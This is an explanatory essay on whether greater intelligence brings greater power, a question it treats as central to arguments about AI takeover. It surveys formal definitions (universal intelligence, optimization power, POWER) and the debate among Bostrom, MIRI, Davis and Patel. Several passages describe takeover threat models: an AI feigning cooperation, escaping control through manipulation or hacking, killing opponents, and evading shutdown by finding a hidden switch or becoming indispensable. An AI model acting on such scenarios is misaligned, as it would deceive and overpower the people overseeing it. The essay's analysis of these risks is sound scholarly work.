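# Does greater intelligence mean greater power to achieve goals?

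## What "intelligence", "power" and "ambition" mean in this dispute

Researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether greater intelligence brings greater power to achieve goals. The question matters because many researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI systems that far exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Some of them fear takeover, in which an AI system or a group of systems gains control over society against human wishes. That fear assumes that the systems would pursue goals, that those goals would conflict with what people want, and that the systems would be able to achieve them anyway. Only the third assumption is about the power that intelligence gives, and a person can doubt it while accepting the other two.

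Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, reduces the argument to three premises and then lists its gaps. The third premise is that superhuman systems with bad goals would be capable of taking control of the future. Grace describes two ways this could happen. In the fast version, the systems destroy humanity quickly through superior technology or scheming, perhaps after a cycle of improving themselves. In the slow version, they accumulate resources and influence more successfully than people do "because of the AI having far greater intelligence". Both versions rely on the inference that systems far more intelligent than us would be able to overpower us. The best-known defence of that inference is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

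The strength of the inference from greater intelligence to greater power depends on what "intelligence" means. Someone who calls an AI system intelligent after watching it solve a hard mathematical problem usually means that it reasons well, while someone who predicts that an intelligent system would outmanoeuvre governments means that it would succeed at what it set out to do. These are different properties, and inferring one from the other requires an argument.

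### The terms

A clerk in a health ministry wants the government to change a rule about vaccination. Cognitive ability here means how well the clerk can reason, learn and solve problems, which is what intelligence tests measure in people. A modern Stanford-Binet test, for instance, covers reasoning, knowledge, work with quantities, visual and spatial processing, and working memory. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that such tests are among the most stable in psychology and predict academic performance well. But an IQ score only places a person within a group whose average is set at 100. It means little for machines, some of which may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. The nearest equivalent to cognitive ability in AI systems is capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks in tests or everyday use.

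Goal-achieving intelligence is the broader ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations. It includes any mental trait or skill that helps, such as patience and a sense of what other people will tolerate. A clerk with an average test score who reads colleagues well may have more of it than a clerk with a very high score who does not.

The minister upstairs may be no cleverer than the clerk on either count, but can change the rule with a signature. They differ in position, meaning everything outside an agent's mind that helps it act: authority, money, tools, allies and access. An "agent" here is anything that acts towards a goal, whether a person, a company or an AI system. Power is how much an agent can bring about, given both its skill and its position.

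A goal is ambitious if it is large and difficult, so that reaching it takes many steps, much time, or the cooperation or defeat of other people. For the clerk, clearing the day's post is unambitious, changing the rule is fairly ambitious, and bringing down the government is more ambitious still. Two agents with the same power can differ completely in ambition. One rough measure of how large a task an AI system can manage is its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Agents also misjudge what they can manage. Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence of success matches how often it succeeds, and a badly calibrated agent may take on goals that a better calibrated one of equal power would not attempt.

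The dispute is largely about returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves with each further gain in intelligence, other things equal. Those other things are mostly matters of the agent's position, and three attempts to define intelligence or power mathematically treat position very differently.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter, who both later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

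In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going, and the agent responds with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar for being right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time, but an intelligent player who notices that the coins are biased will change the guess. Almost any task can be described this way, because the goal is whatever the environment rewards.

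The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where the symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, in the form of a rule that picks an action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
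- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

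The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent scores well if it does well in most simple environments and in a fair number of complicated ones. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It weighs every possible environment and future before each move, and no computer could run it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that the score itself is computable only in the limit, so any practical test has to approximate it.

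This formula accounts for the agent's position through the environments. The agent's actions affect everything in some environments and nothing in others. The sum includes both kinds, so only the agent varies.

The weights raise a harder problem, because they depend on the reference machine and mathematics gives no basis for choosing one machine as the right one. If a translator program of c bits lets one machine imitate another, switching machines changes the complexity of anything by roughly c bits at most. That change is negligible for a long string of data, but it can have a large effect on the weights because they are powers of two. A 20-bit shift in complexity changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

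Hibbard (2008) had already shown that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how far the bias can go, undermining a measure Hutter had helped to invent. An environment can be set up so that one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings none. The definition allows this environment to have 99.9% of the weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it starts with the right action and below 0.001 if it doesn't, however it behaves in other environments. If AIXI starts with the wrong action, it scores near the bottom of the scale.

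The same trick works in the other direction. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If that environment has enough weight, the policy scores very close to the maximum. This works for any policy that a computer can follow, including "do nothing".

They regard the machines behind these results as unnatural and hope that someone will find a natural one, but so far nobody has. The attempt they discuss was to find a stable way to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no such weighting exists. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on a standard machine only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine.

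It is still meaningful to call one agent more intelligent than another. In practice nobody would put 99.9% of the weight on one strange environment, and an agent that beats another in every environment beats it under any weights. But most comparisons are less one-sided, so someone has to decide which situations count and by how much. For a question about control over human society, the situations that count are the ones this world contains. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. AIXI would beat Google's driving software at nearly everything except driving, but nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start out knowing a good deal about Earth do better here. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a similar position. It endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across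 many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for Legg and Hutter's weighting of those environments.

### Optimization power

A different approach starts from results. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, proposed to ask how small a target the agent has hit. List the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's own preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one that came about. With N possible outcomes, of which n are at least that good,

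optimization power = log₂(N / n)

and the unit is the bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, gives a small example. An agent that gets its second choice out of eight has reached an outcome that only two of the eight match or beat. Eight divided by two is four, which is two bits. An outcome in the best millionth is worth about 20 bits.

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they seldom are. The usual fix is to ask how likely an outcome that good would have been if the agent had done nothing, but the score then depends on that default probability. A commenter on the review observes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so an agent's score may mostly reflect where it is. The same commenter suspects that finding the right default amounts to solving the whole problem.

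The measure also depends on ambition, because a modest goal caps the score whatever the agent could have done. Suppose an AI system cares only that a certain coin does not land heads on its next toss. It can score at most about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds an energy supply around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone. A small target is also not always hard to hit. Another commenter compared two tasks that each call for ten million binary digits. If no two neighbouring digits may match, only two strings qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. If the digits must form a pleasant song, the task is much harder, but far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yudkowsky answered that the alternating string really is harder for a blind searcher to find, and that it looks easy only because a human sees the short program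 at once. That seems right as a defence of the measure, but it also means that bits are a poor guide to ambition as people ordinarily understand it.

For the link with power, the telling objection came in the first reply to the post. The commenter, evidently the economist Robin Hanson, asked what distinguished this quantity from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Others sharpened the point in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Tell the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, and the village idiot can now steer the world further than Einstein could. Conversely, a vastly intelligent program on a computer with no way to act on the outside world steers nothing. Optimization power, in other words, is close to power in the sense defined above: it mixes skill with position and reports the total. (The vocabulary in this literature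 is a trap. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "optimization power" as a name for Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence, which is something else.)

In a follow-up, Yudkowsky proposed to define intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources the agent uses. He had never meant to equate the two. Hanson found this definition too crude. He suggested that economists would write a production function, an equation that gives output in terms of every input, and then ask how fast output rises as one input grows and the others stay fixed. When that input is intelligence, the rate is the return to intelligence. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky granted part of this. A mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing steps has the same ratio as one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion, but one may be much better designed than the other. He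 admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", and that he might have to settle for a ranking in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

That fallback is sensible, but a comparison on equal resources shows who would win from equal positions, while the argument for takeover concerns a contest in which one side starts with control of the armies, the courts and the power stations.

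### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition of power on an agent's position. It adopts the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and defines this exactly for a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states, a set of actions available in each, and fixed probabilities for which state comes next. The paper writes the defined term in capitals, which helps distinguish it from the everyday word.

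POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here, s is the state the agent starts in. R is one possible goal, expressed as a reward for each state, and R(s) is the reward for the starting state. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward that any policy could collect from s under the goal R. E is the average over goals drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't choose where it starts, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

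Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in a dead end gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to a neighboring state can take the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With nine states within reach, the average is 9/10. POWER therefore rises with the number of options, even though the agent's goal hasn't been specified.

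The figures assume a particular distribution of goals and an agent that always acts perfectly, which is what V* represents. Turner and colleagues make the dependence on goals clear: if the only goal considered is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the greatest POWER of all. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later extended the results about seeking power to many imperfect ways of choosing. But the definition above holds skill fixed at its maximum and measures how POWER changes with the agent's position.

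Universal intelligence, Υ(π), compares agents using a sum that doesn't separate out the effect of any particular position, while POWER(s, γ) compares states and always assumes an ideal agent. The argument about AI depends on what a cleverer agent gains in a particular position, which neither formula alone can show.

A small extension of the example shows that, in this toy world, skill and position each add nothing without the other. An agent that picks at random averages 1/2 whether it is in the dead end or has two or nine states within reach, because it cannot tell the options apart. The perfect agent averages no more than the random one in the dead end, about 0.17 more with two options and 0.4 more with nine.

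### Skill and position together

Real cases are less stark. In the ministry example, a novice and an expert might each try to get the vaccination rule changed within a year, once as a clerk and once as the minister. The success rates below are invented.

| | Clerk | Minister | Gain from position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Expert | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Gain from skill | 10 points | 30 points | |

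Skill and position both help, and each helps more when combined with the other. Expertise adds 10 percentage points to a clerk's chance of changing the rule and 30 to a minister's. Promotion adds 40 points for a novice and 60 for an expert. The pattern depends on the unit, since in relative terms expertise doubles the clerk's chance but raises the minister's by only 60%. Points are the right unit for anyone who cares how often the rule changes.

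The novice minister also beats the expert clerk by a wide margin. An observer who saw only which of them got their way, and didn't know what position each held, would conclude that the novice was more able. People make this mistake when they infer great intelligence from great success, or when they infer that intelligence counts for little because successful people are often unremarkable.

The table leaves out two things that matter for AI. First, it holds position fixed, but an able clerk may become a minister, so some of the apparent effect of position is a delayed effect of skill. Second, it stops at "expert", and its figures don't determine what a third row would contain for an agent as far beyond the expert as the expert is beyond a child. Someone who accepts the step from intelligence to power expects that agent to succeed nearly every time, even as a clerk, by finding routes nobody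 else has noticed or by getting the minister's job. A doubter might put the chance of success at 25%, because the rule still needs a signature that the clerk does not have.

### Whether the link is true by definition

If intelligence means success at achieving goals, then a far more intelligent system is by definition far better at achieving them, and no evidence is needed to show it.

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then Stalin was one of the most intelligent people who ever lived. He ruled one of the largest states in history for a quarter of a century and bent it to his purposes to a degree that few people have matched. Yet hardly anyone believes he was that intelligent, and hardly anyone who imagines a superintelligence is imagining a more powerful Stalin. The problem is that, under this definition, everything the Soviet state did at his command counts as his own intelligence.

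Legg and Hutter have a good reply. They define intelligence by how well an agent would do across a wide range of environments, not by its success in one life, and in most of those environments Stalin would have no secret police. They give an example in which the intelligent choice is fatal. A stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" For the first twelve, "yes" wins the note and "no" loses it. By the thirteenth, any sensible player is saying "yes", but the stranger has planned all along to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "no" and live. For Legg and Hutter, a choice is intelligent if it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

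The reply saves the definition, but once intelligence means average success over many situations, a higher score no longer guarantees success in any one of them. By definition, more intelligence still brings more success on average, over the chosen environments with the chosen weights. Whether a system with a high average would prevail in this world, from the position it will occupy, is a separate question. Leike and Hutter's result illustrates how little can be concluded from the average alone.

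*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, accuses Bostrom of repeatedly shifting between meanings of "intelligence" within his argument. It says his book uses the word for the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, for a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, and for skill at prediction and planning. The forecast that a machine would quickly raise its own intelligence depends on the single quantity, while the forecast that it would acquire a whole set of "superpowers", such as hacking, social manipulation and strategy, depends on the full range of human abilities. A machine that was only good at prediction and planning might lack several of these superpowers.

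A commenter replied that a few features of the mind may well account for nearly all human reasoning ability, and that a machine could improve several abilities at once without any single number called intelligence. Both points are fair. Different abilities may rise together, and if they do, the equivocation is harmless. But whether they do is an empirical question, and calling them all "intelligence" does not answer it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, is more careful here than most writers and distinguishes what people intuitively regard as intelligence from numerical scores such as IQ.

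Alternatively, intelligence can mean cognitive ability, or capability for machines. "More intelligence brings more power" then becomes an empirical claim. It could be false, true only up to a point, or true for agents who already hold good positions and nearly irrelevant for the rest. This reading also fits the evidence people cite when they say AI systems are becoming more intelligent, which is mostly tests and completed tasks.

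Evidence from people bears on the claim, but Yudkowsky pointed out a limit in his exchange with Hanson. Everything economists know about the value of IQ comes from differences among humans, while the argument about AI concerns a gap that may be much larger. He illustrated this by asking how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

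## The case that much greater intelligence brings much greater power

Comparisons between species, such as Yudkowsky's between humans and chimpanzees, are important to the case for AI takeover. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person, yet people decide where chimpanzees live and whether they survive. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* attributes our species' dominant position to capabilities that human brains have and other animals' brains lack. Just as the fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, our own fate might depend on machines if they came to surpass us in general intelligence.

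### Humans and other species

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. Our ancestors had no remarkable claws, teeth or armour, so nobody judging them by the standards of other animals would have guessed that humans would one day drive tanks. They defeated lions by inventing weapons, which changed what the fight involved, rather than by biting harder.

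Yudkowsky uses this history to answer the common retort that intelligence is no match for a gun, or for money. Both exist, he argues, because people were clever enough to invent them. He also argues that enthusiasm and social skill are products of the brain, although people often contrast them with intelligence, as when they picture a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120. The qualities that made the executive rich come from the brain too, and chimpanzees don't have enough of them to run a company. Yudkowsky therefore credits human dominance to something close to goal-achieving intelligence.

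This is a good argument about species over long periods, but it is weaker when applied to a single newcomer. Human intelligence produced the gun, but a gun works for whoever holds it, and brilliance alone doesn't protect an unarmed person. To conclude from this history that an AI system could take over, one would also have to show that it could acquire or outdo the weapons, money and institutions that people already have.

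It is also unclear which mental ability made the difference. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's discussion page for the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, one person asked why general intelligence should get the credit, when a better ability to store information and pass it on might explain human success just as well. Another thought that people of 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet. Someone else pointed out that Palaeolithic people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

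Even if humans owe most of their power over other species to accumulated culture, the comparison between species still gives some reason to worry about machines, because computers store and share information far better than people do. The concern would then be more about a large population of systems with a growing stock of shared knowledge than about a single artificial genius.

### Why Einstein is the wrong comparison

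Yudkowsky thinks people are misled when they picture a superintelligence as Einstein, who did not rule the world, as they tend to do. The whole range from the village idiot to Einstein, he writes, "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human." Political geniuses such as Bismarck are in the dot too. On this view, the many clever people who fail to get their way are very weak evidence about what a mind far outside the dot could do.

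The game of Go offers some support. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, reports that Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the strongest within about a year. It also reports that AlphaGo Zero went from no skill at the game to playing far better than any human in three days, without training on human games. Such fast progress is what we would expect if the gap between an ordinary professional and a champion is small compared with the full range of possible skill.

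Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, points out in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, that we have no useful measure of intelligence across animals, or even a definition. He accepts that Einstein and the village idiot are close together compared with a man and a mouse, and calls the point important. But how close they are depends on the unit. If we count discoveries in physics, the village idiot and the mouse both score zero, and Einstein is far ahead of both.

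If differences between people are too small to tell us what a vast gap in intelligence would do, they cannot show either that it would bring vast power or that it wouldn't. The case for vast power has to rest on the comparison with other species and on the particular advantages that machines could have.

### What machines could have that brains lack

Bostrom lists those advantages in some detail, and *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI's reply to Davis's review, summarizes them. Some come from hardware. Computers can have faster and more numerous computing elements, quicker internal communication, larger memories, greater reliability, longer lives and better sensors. Others come from software. Developers can edit a program, copy it, give the copies the same goals, let them share memories, and add new modules or algorithms, almost none of which is possible with a brain.

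Bostrom distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many minds so well that the group far outperforms any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, just as people think better than other animals. A single system could have all three advantages.

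The physical limits on brains seem arbitrary compared with those on AI systems. According to MIRI, human brains stopped growing partly because the birth canal could not widen further without interfering with walking upright. Developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

The ability to copy an AI system may matter even more. A hospital that wants a second excellent surgeon has to wait many years for one to train, whereas a company with one excellent AI system can have a thousand as soon as it has the chips to run them. What the copies can achieve also depends on how well they coordinate. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an essay on the same review, notes that no government or corporation has ever taken over the world, which might suggest a ceiling on what any organised group can achieve.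 Bostrom answers that human organisations lose efficiency as they grow, because of bureaucracy, leaked secrets and employees with their own aims. The parts of an AI system might have no separate aims. But copies that start out identical will receive different tasks and information, and someone would still have to make sure that they kept working together.

### The six cognitive superpowers

Bostrom's account of how an advantage in thinking would become power in the world centres on six abilities that he calls cognitive superpowers. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization (*Superintelligence 8*).

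| Superpower | What a system could get from it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A better mind, and through it the abilities it still lacks |
| Strategizing | Progress towards distant goals, and ways around opposition |
| Social manipulation | Human supporters, influence over what people do, and escape from human control |
| Hacking | Stolen computers, money and infrastructure, and another route of escape |
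| Technology research | Military force, surveillance and transport into space |
| Economic productivity | Money to spend on everything else |

These abilities strengthen one another. A system that is good at AI research but clumsy with people could use the research to build its own social skills. Money buys hardware, which can run more copies of the system to do more research. In the example of the vaccination rule, the superintelligent clerk would soon gain a more powerful position. Defenders of this case agree that position matters, but they expect a sufficiently intelligent system to acquire it, which is their best answer to anyone who thinks power depends mainly on position.

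Bostrom's takeover scenario has four stages. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It then takes over most of that work from them and perhaps develops any superpowers it lacks. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally it carries out its plan openly, perhaps beginning by killing the people who could oppose it.

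A system with all six superpowers would win almost by definition, since having them means exceeding everyone else combined. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second stage, which assumes that a system could go from being useful to outclassing the rest of the world. Whether it could depends on how much more intelligence it gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls these gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and poses open questions about them.

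The secrecy in the third stage matters too, since people can react to a rival that they notice. A commenter on the reading group's page worried about a trading system that gathered a significant share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would sooner close its stock markets and make people buy shares in person, on paper. The reply is half a joke, but money buys things only while other people agree to honour it. Ownership of a tenth of the world economy would also be much harder to hide than a stolen password, which a system could plausibly keep secret for years.

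### A million times faster

Speed is the advantage that lends itself best to arithmetic. Bostrom argues that a mind could physically run at least a million times faster than a human brain. MIRI quotes the reasons: light travels more than a million times faster than signals along nerves, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. A year contains about 8,766 hours, so

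1 hour × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 hours of thought

1,000,000 ÷ 8,766 ≈ 114 years

MIRI estimates that an AI could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, 2,700 years in a day, and 250,000 years in three months. It imagines a small community of AI scientists whose only advantage over human scientists is this speed, and concludes that discoveries that would take people tens of thousands of years could arrive "by Tuesday."

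MIRI's later essay *The Problem* uses a more modest figure. It describes, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would make about two centuries of scientific progress each week. MIRI expects such a nation to win a war against the rest of us for the same reason a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

The arithmetic starts from the speed of components, but a mind built from fast components may need far more steps for each thought. In its reply to Davis, MIRI accepts that an AI system unlike a human might be slower than people at some tasks. The arithmetic also treats years of thought as years of progress, but a century of human science is the work of a huge number of people. A handful of scientists thinking for 115 years would not reproduce it, although making enough copies of them could close the gap.

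The largest omission is time spent waiting. Drugs take time to act, crops take time to grow, and some questions in physics can't be answered until someone builds a particle accelerator. Suppose, for illustration, that a research project takes ten years, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. If thinking became a million times faster, the nine years would shrink to under five minutes, but the year of waiting would remain, so the project would still take about a tenth as long as before. At ten thousand times human speed, the thinking would take about eight hours, so the further hundredfold increase saves less than a working day.

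MIRI accepts that faster thinking would not speed up every part of a project, just as a car that goes a hundred times faster does not get the groceries home a hundred times sooner. But it argues that fast thinkers would work on reducing the time they spend waiting for experiments. Google's programmers can test several designs a day, so they test freely, while the designers of space probes can't, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations to need fewer tests. Every experiment would be slow for a very fast mind, which would have time to plan each one as carefully as a space mission. It would also have a reason to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and build things much faster than human-scale equipment.

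Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same point in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* suggests that a system could sometimes skip experiments by taking its ten best guesses about how some part of nature works and building a complicated device that functions whichever guess is true.

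How much time these tricks would save depends on the field, and nobody can work that out in advance. But they would matter even if some waiting remained. If they cut the year of experiments in the hypothetical ten-year project to a month, the whole project would take a month, and research of that kind would run 120 times faster. A century of it would fit into ten months. The millionfold figure is therefore a poor forecast of progress, but a much smaller speed-up could give one side an enormous lead if the other side lacked the same systems.

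### Prediction and steering

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with a chapter on intelligence as humanity's special power, so the species comparison still comes first. The book is more explicit than the earlier writings about what intelligence is. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another part of the supplement, compares it to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn another form of energy into motion. Similarly, anything that does the work of intelligence counts as intelligent. That work consists of prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome.

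Predictions have an objective measure of success, because there is only one reality to check them against, but some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 80% likely. If the score is the probability given to whatever happened, an honest forecast averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while a false claim of certainty averages 0.8. If the score is the natural logarithm of that probability, the honest forecast averages about −0.50 and a forecast of 99% averages about −0.93. A claim of certainty that turns out wrong scores minus infinity. The logarithmic score therefore rewards good calibration, and developers use a score of this kind to train AI systems to predict text.

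Steering has no such common standard, because two equally skilled minds can aim at different things. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may predict the same battle equally well and want opposite results. As minds improve, their predictions converge, but their goals can remain just as different. Prediction and steering also overlap in practice, because predicting the physical world well often involves steering, such as planning experiments and changing the plan when the equipment turns out to be too weak.

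This definition is attractive because it shows how thinking turns into resources. The supplement points out that Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years by judging one bank's prospects better than the market did. Anyone who could predict most share prices much better than the market, most of the time, would get rich extremely fast. Because nobody gets rich that fast, Yudkowsky and Soares infer that almost nobody knows better than the market about most share prices. Whether any mind could depends on the limits of prediction.

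Their example of steering is Stockfish, a chess program that forces the game towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. MIRI's essay quotes Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, who asks his audience to think of the world as a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make better moves than humans. But chess rewards skill unusually well. Both players start with the same pieces, whereas a machine that sought control of society would start with far fewer resources than humans have. Chess players also see the whole board, know all the rules, and don't have to wait for experiments or persuade anyone to cooperate.

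### Davis's objections and MIRI's replies

Bostrom says that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis's best objection is that a much larger increase took place before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to relate to us as a man does to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse. Elephants have vastly larger brains than mice, but mice live much as they would without elephants.

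MIRI answers that the advantages on Bostrom's list, such as thinking a million times faster, are much larger than any gap between elephants and mice. It adds that evolution would have trouble producing these advantages, so their absence from nature is weak evidence that engineers couldn't build them. The essay on Davis's review also objects that Davis confuses intelligence with brain size. The objection is fair, because elephants have larger brains than people too, which makes size a bad guide to intelligence.

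Davis also argued that a large mental gain need not bring a proportionate gain in power, and pointing to an even larger mental gain doesn't answer that. The evolutionary record seems to show that bigger brains brought animals modest benefits for a very long time, and that the benefits then rose steeply somewhere in the human line. An AI system that has learned from human writing starts after that rise, with language and science already available to it, so the elephant is a poor model for it. We can't tell from the record whether there is a second steep rise beyond the human level. Part of Davis's objection therefore stands, since the species comparison supplies only one case of enormous returns to intelligence, which is weak support for a general rule.

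Bostrom is more cautious here than his critics suggest. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he imagines learning that a future AI system has an IQ of 6,455, and concludes that we would have no idea what it could do, since it might just have a collection of tricks for answering test questions.

Davis's argument about speed is weaker, because it holds for a task done alone but not for a contest, where the opponent does not wait. He argues that if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower machine can do anything the faster one can, given ten times as long, so "all that running faster does is to save you time." MIRI asks us to imagine a person who travels back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and who could conceivably come to dominate that world. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* gives the example of a company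 with a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster, and predicts that the company will take over the world unless the potion leaks or the company sells it to a rival. A speed advantage brings dominance only while one side has it to itself. According to the essay, this is roughly where Yudkowsky, who expects one system to pull ahead, disagrees with Hanson, who expects many fast systems to compete.

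Like *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Davis objects that Bostrom's forecast of a rapid rise in intelligence depends on treating it as a single quantity. MIRI replies that the argument works without this assumption. It cites a version by the philosopher David Chalmers based on programming ability, in which good programmers build systems that program even better, and other reasoning abilities improve along with programming. This version still needs the abilities to rise together, and MIRI itself says it is an open question whether the others would keep up with programming. Davis's objection therefore still weakens confident forecasts of a rapid, all-round rise, but not the claim that a system that did become better at all these things would be more powerful.

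Davis also objects that Bostrom treats a superintelligence as essentially omnipotent, able to outsmart eight billion people with ease and, if friendly, to virtually eliminate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and war. MIRI denies that Bostrom claims omnipotence and says that the argument doesn't need it. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though we cannot stop an earthquake. MIRI is right, and the objection fails as Davis worded it.

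What counts as decisive depends on the opponent. Humans have the chance to design AI systems, watch them at work and cut off their power supply, advantages chimpanzees never had over humans. Davis wants people to use these advantages by leaving power grids and nuclear weapons under the control of conventional, well-understood programs, and by fitting any robot that might resist being turned off with a switch it cannot block. The essay on his review replies that a system could behave well until it had found the switch, or until the world's infrastructure depended on it so heavily that turning it off was unthinkable. Finding a hidden switch would take intelligence, but becoming too important to turn off would also take the cooperation of the people who came to depend on the system.

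## The case that power comes from authority, trust and resources

Critics of the takeover argument think that power comes mainly from outside an agent's own mind, from the people who accept its authority and the money, tools and allies it can call on. For example, a system that nobody dares to turn off is in that position because people came to rely on it. If the critics are right, an agent could become much more intelligent and might still gain very little power.

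### Why physicists do not run the world

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the most powerful people in the world don't stand out for their skill with abstract ideas, and that the physicists who do are not in charge. He uses this definition of intelligence because defining it as success at achieving goals would make Stalin a genius. He suspects that extreme power correlates even less with skill at abstract ideas than with height, though he gives no figures.

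In Patel's account, rulers are powerful because they have the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives its president enormous authority. Without that authority, Donald Trump would not command an army, even though he would be just as intelligent.

This explains why the office is powerful, but not why one candidate reached it when many others wanted it. Part of the reason is surely skill at reading audiences and choosing allies. An IQ test measures little of this skill, but it belongs to goal-achieving intelligence, and Patel accepts that a digital mind could have it. His narrower claim is that developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that getting better at such tasks does little to bring power. That may well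 be true of coding, but it depends on which tasks developers choose, and a company could also sell an AI system that is better at negotiating.

Patel blames games for some of the confusion about intelligence and power. The designers of Go and of Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, wanted to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Diplomacy players don't start with a tax office and a police force that already obey them, as a head of government does.

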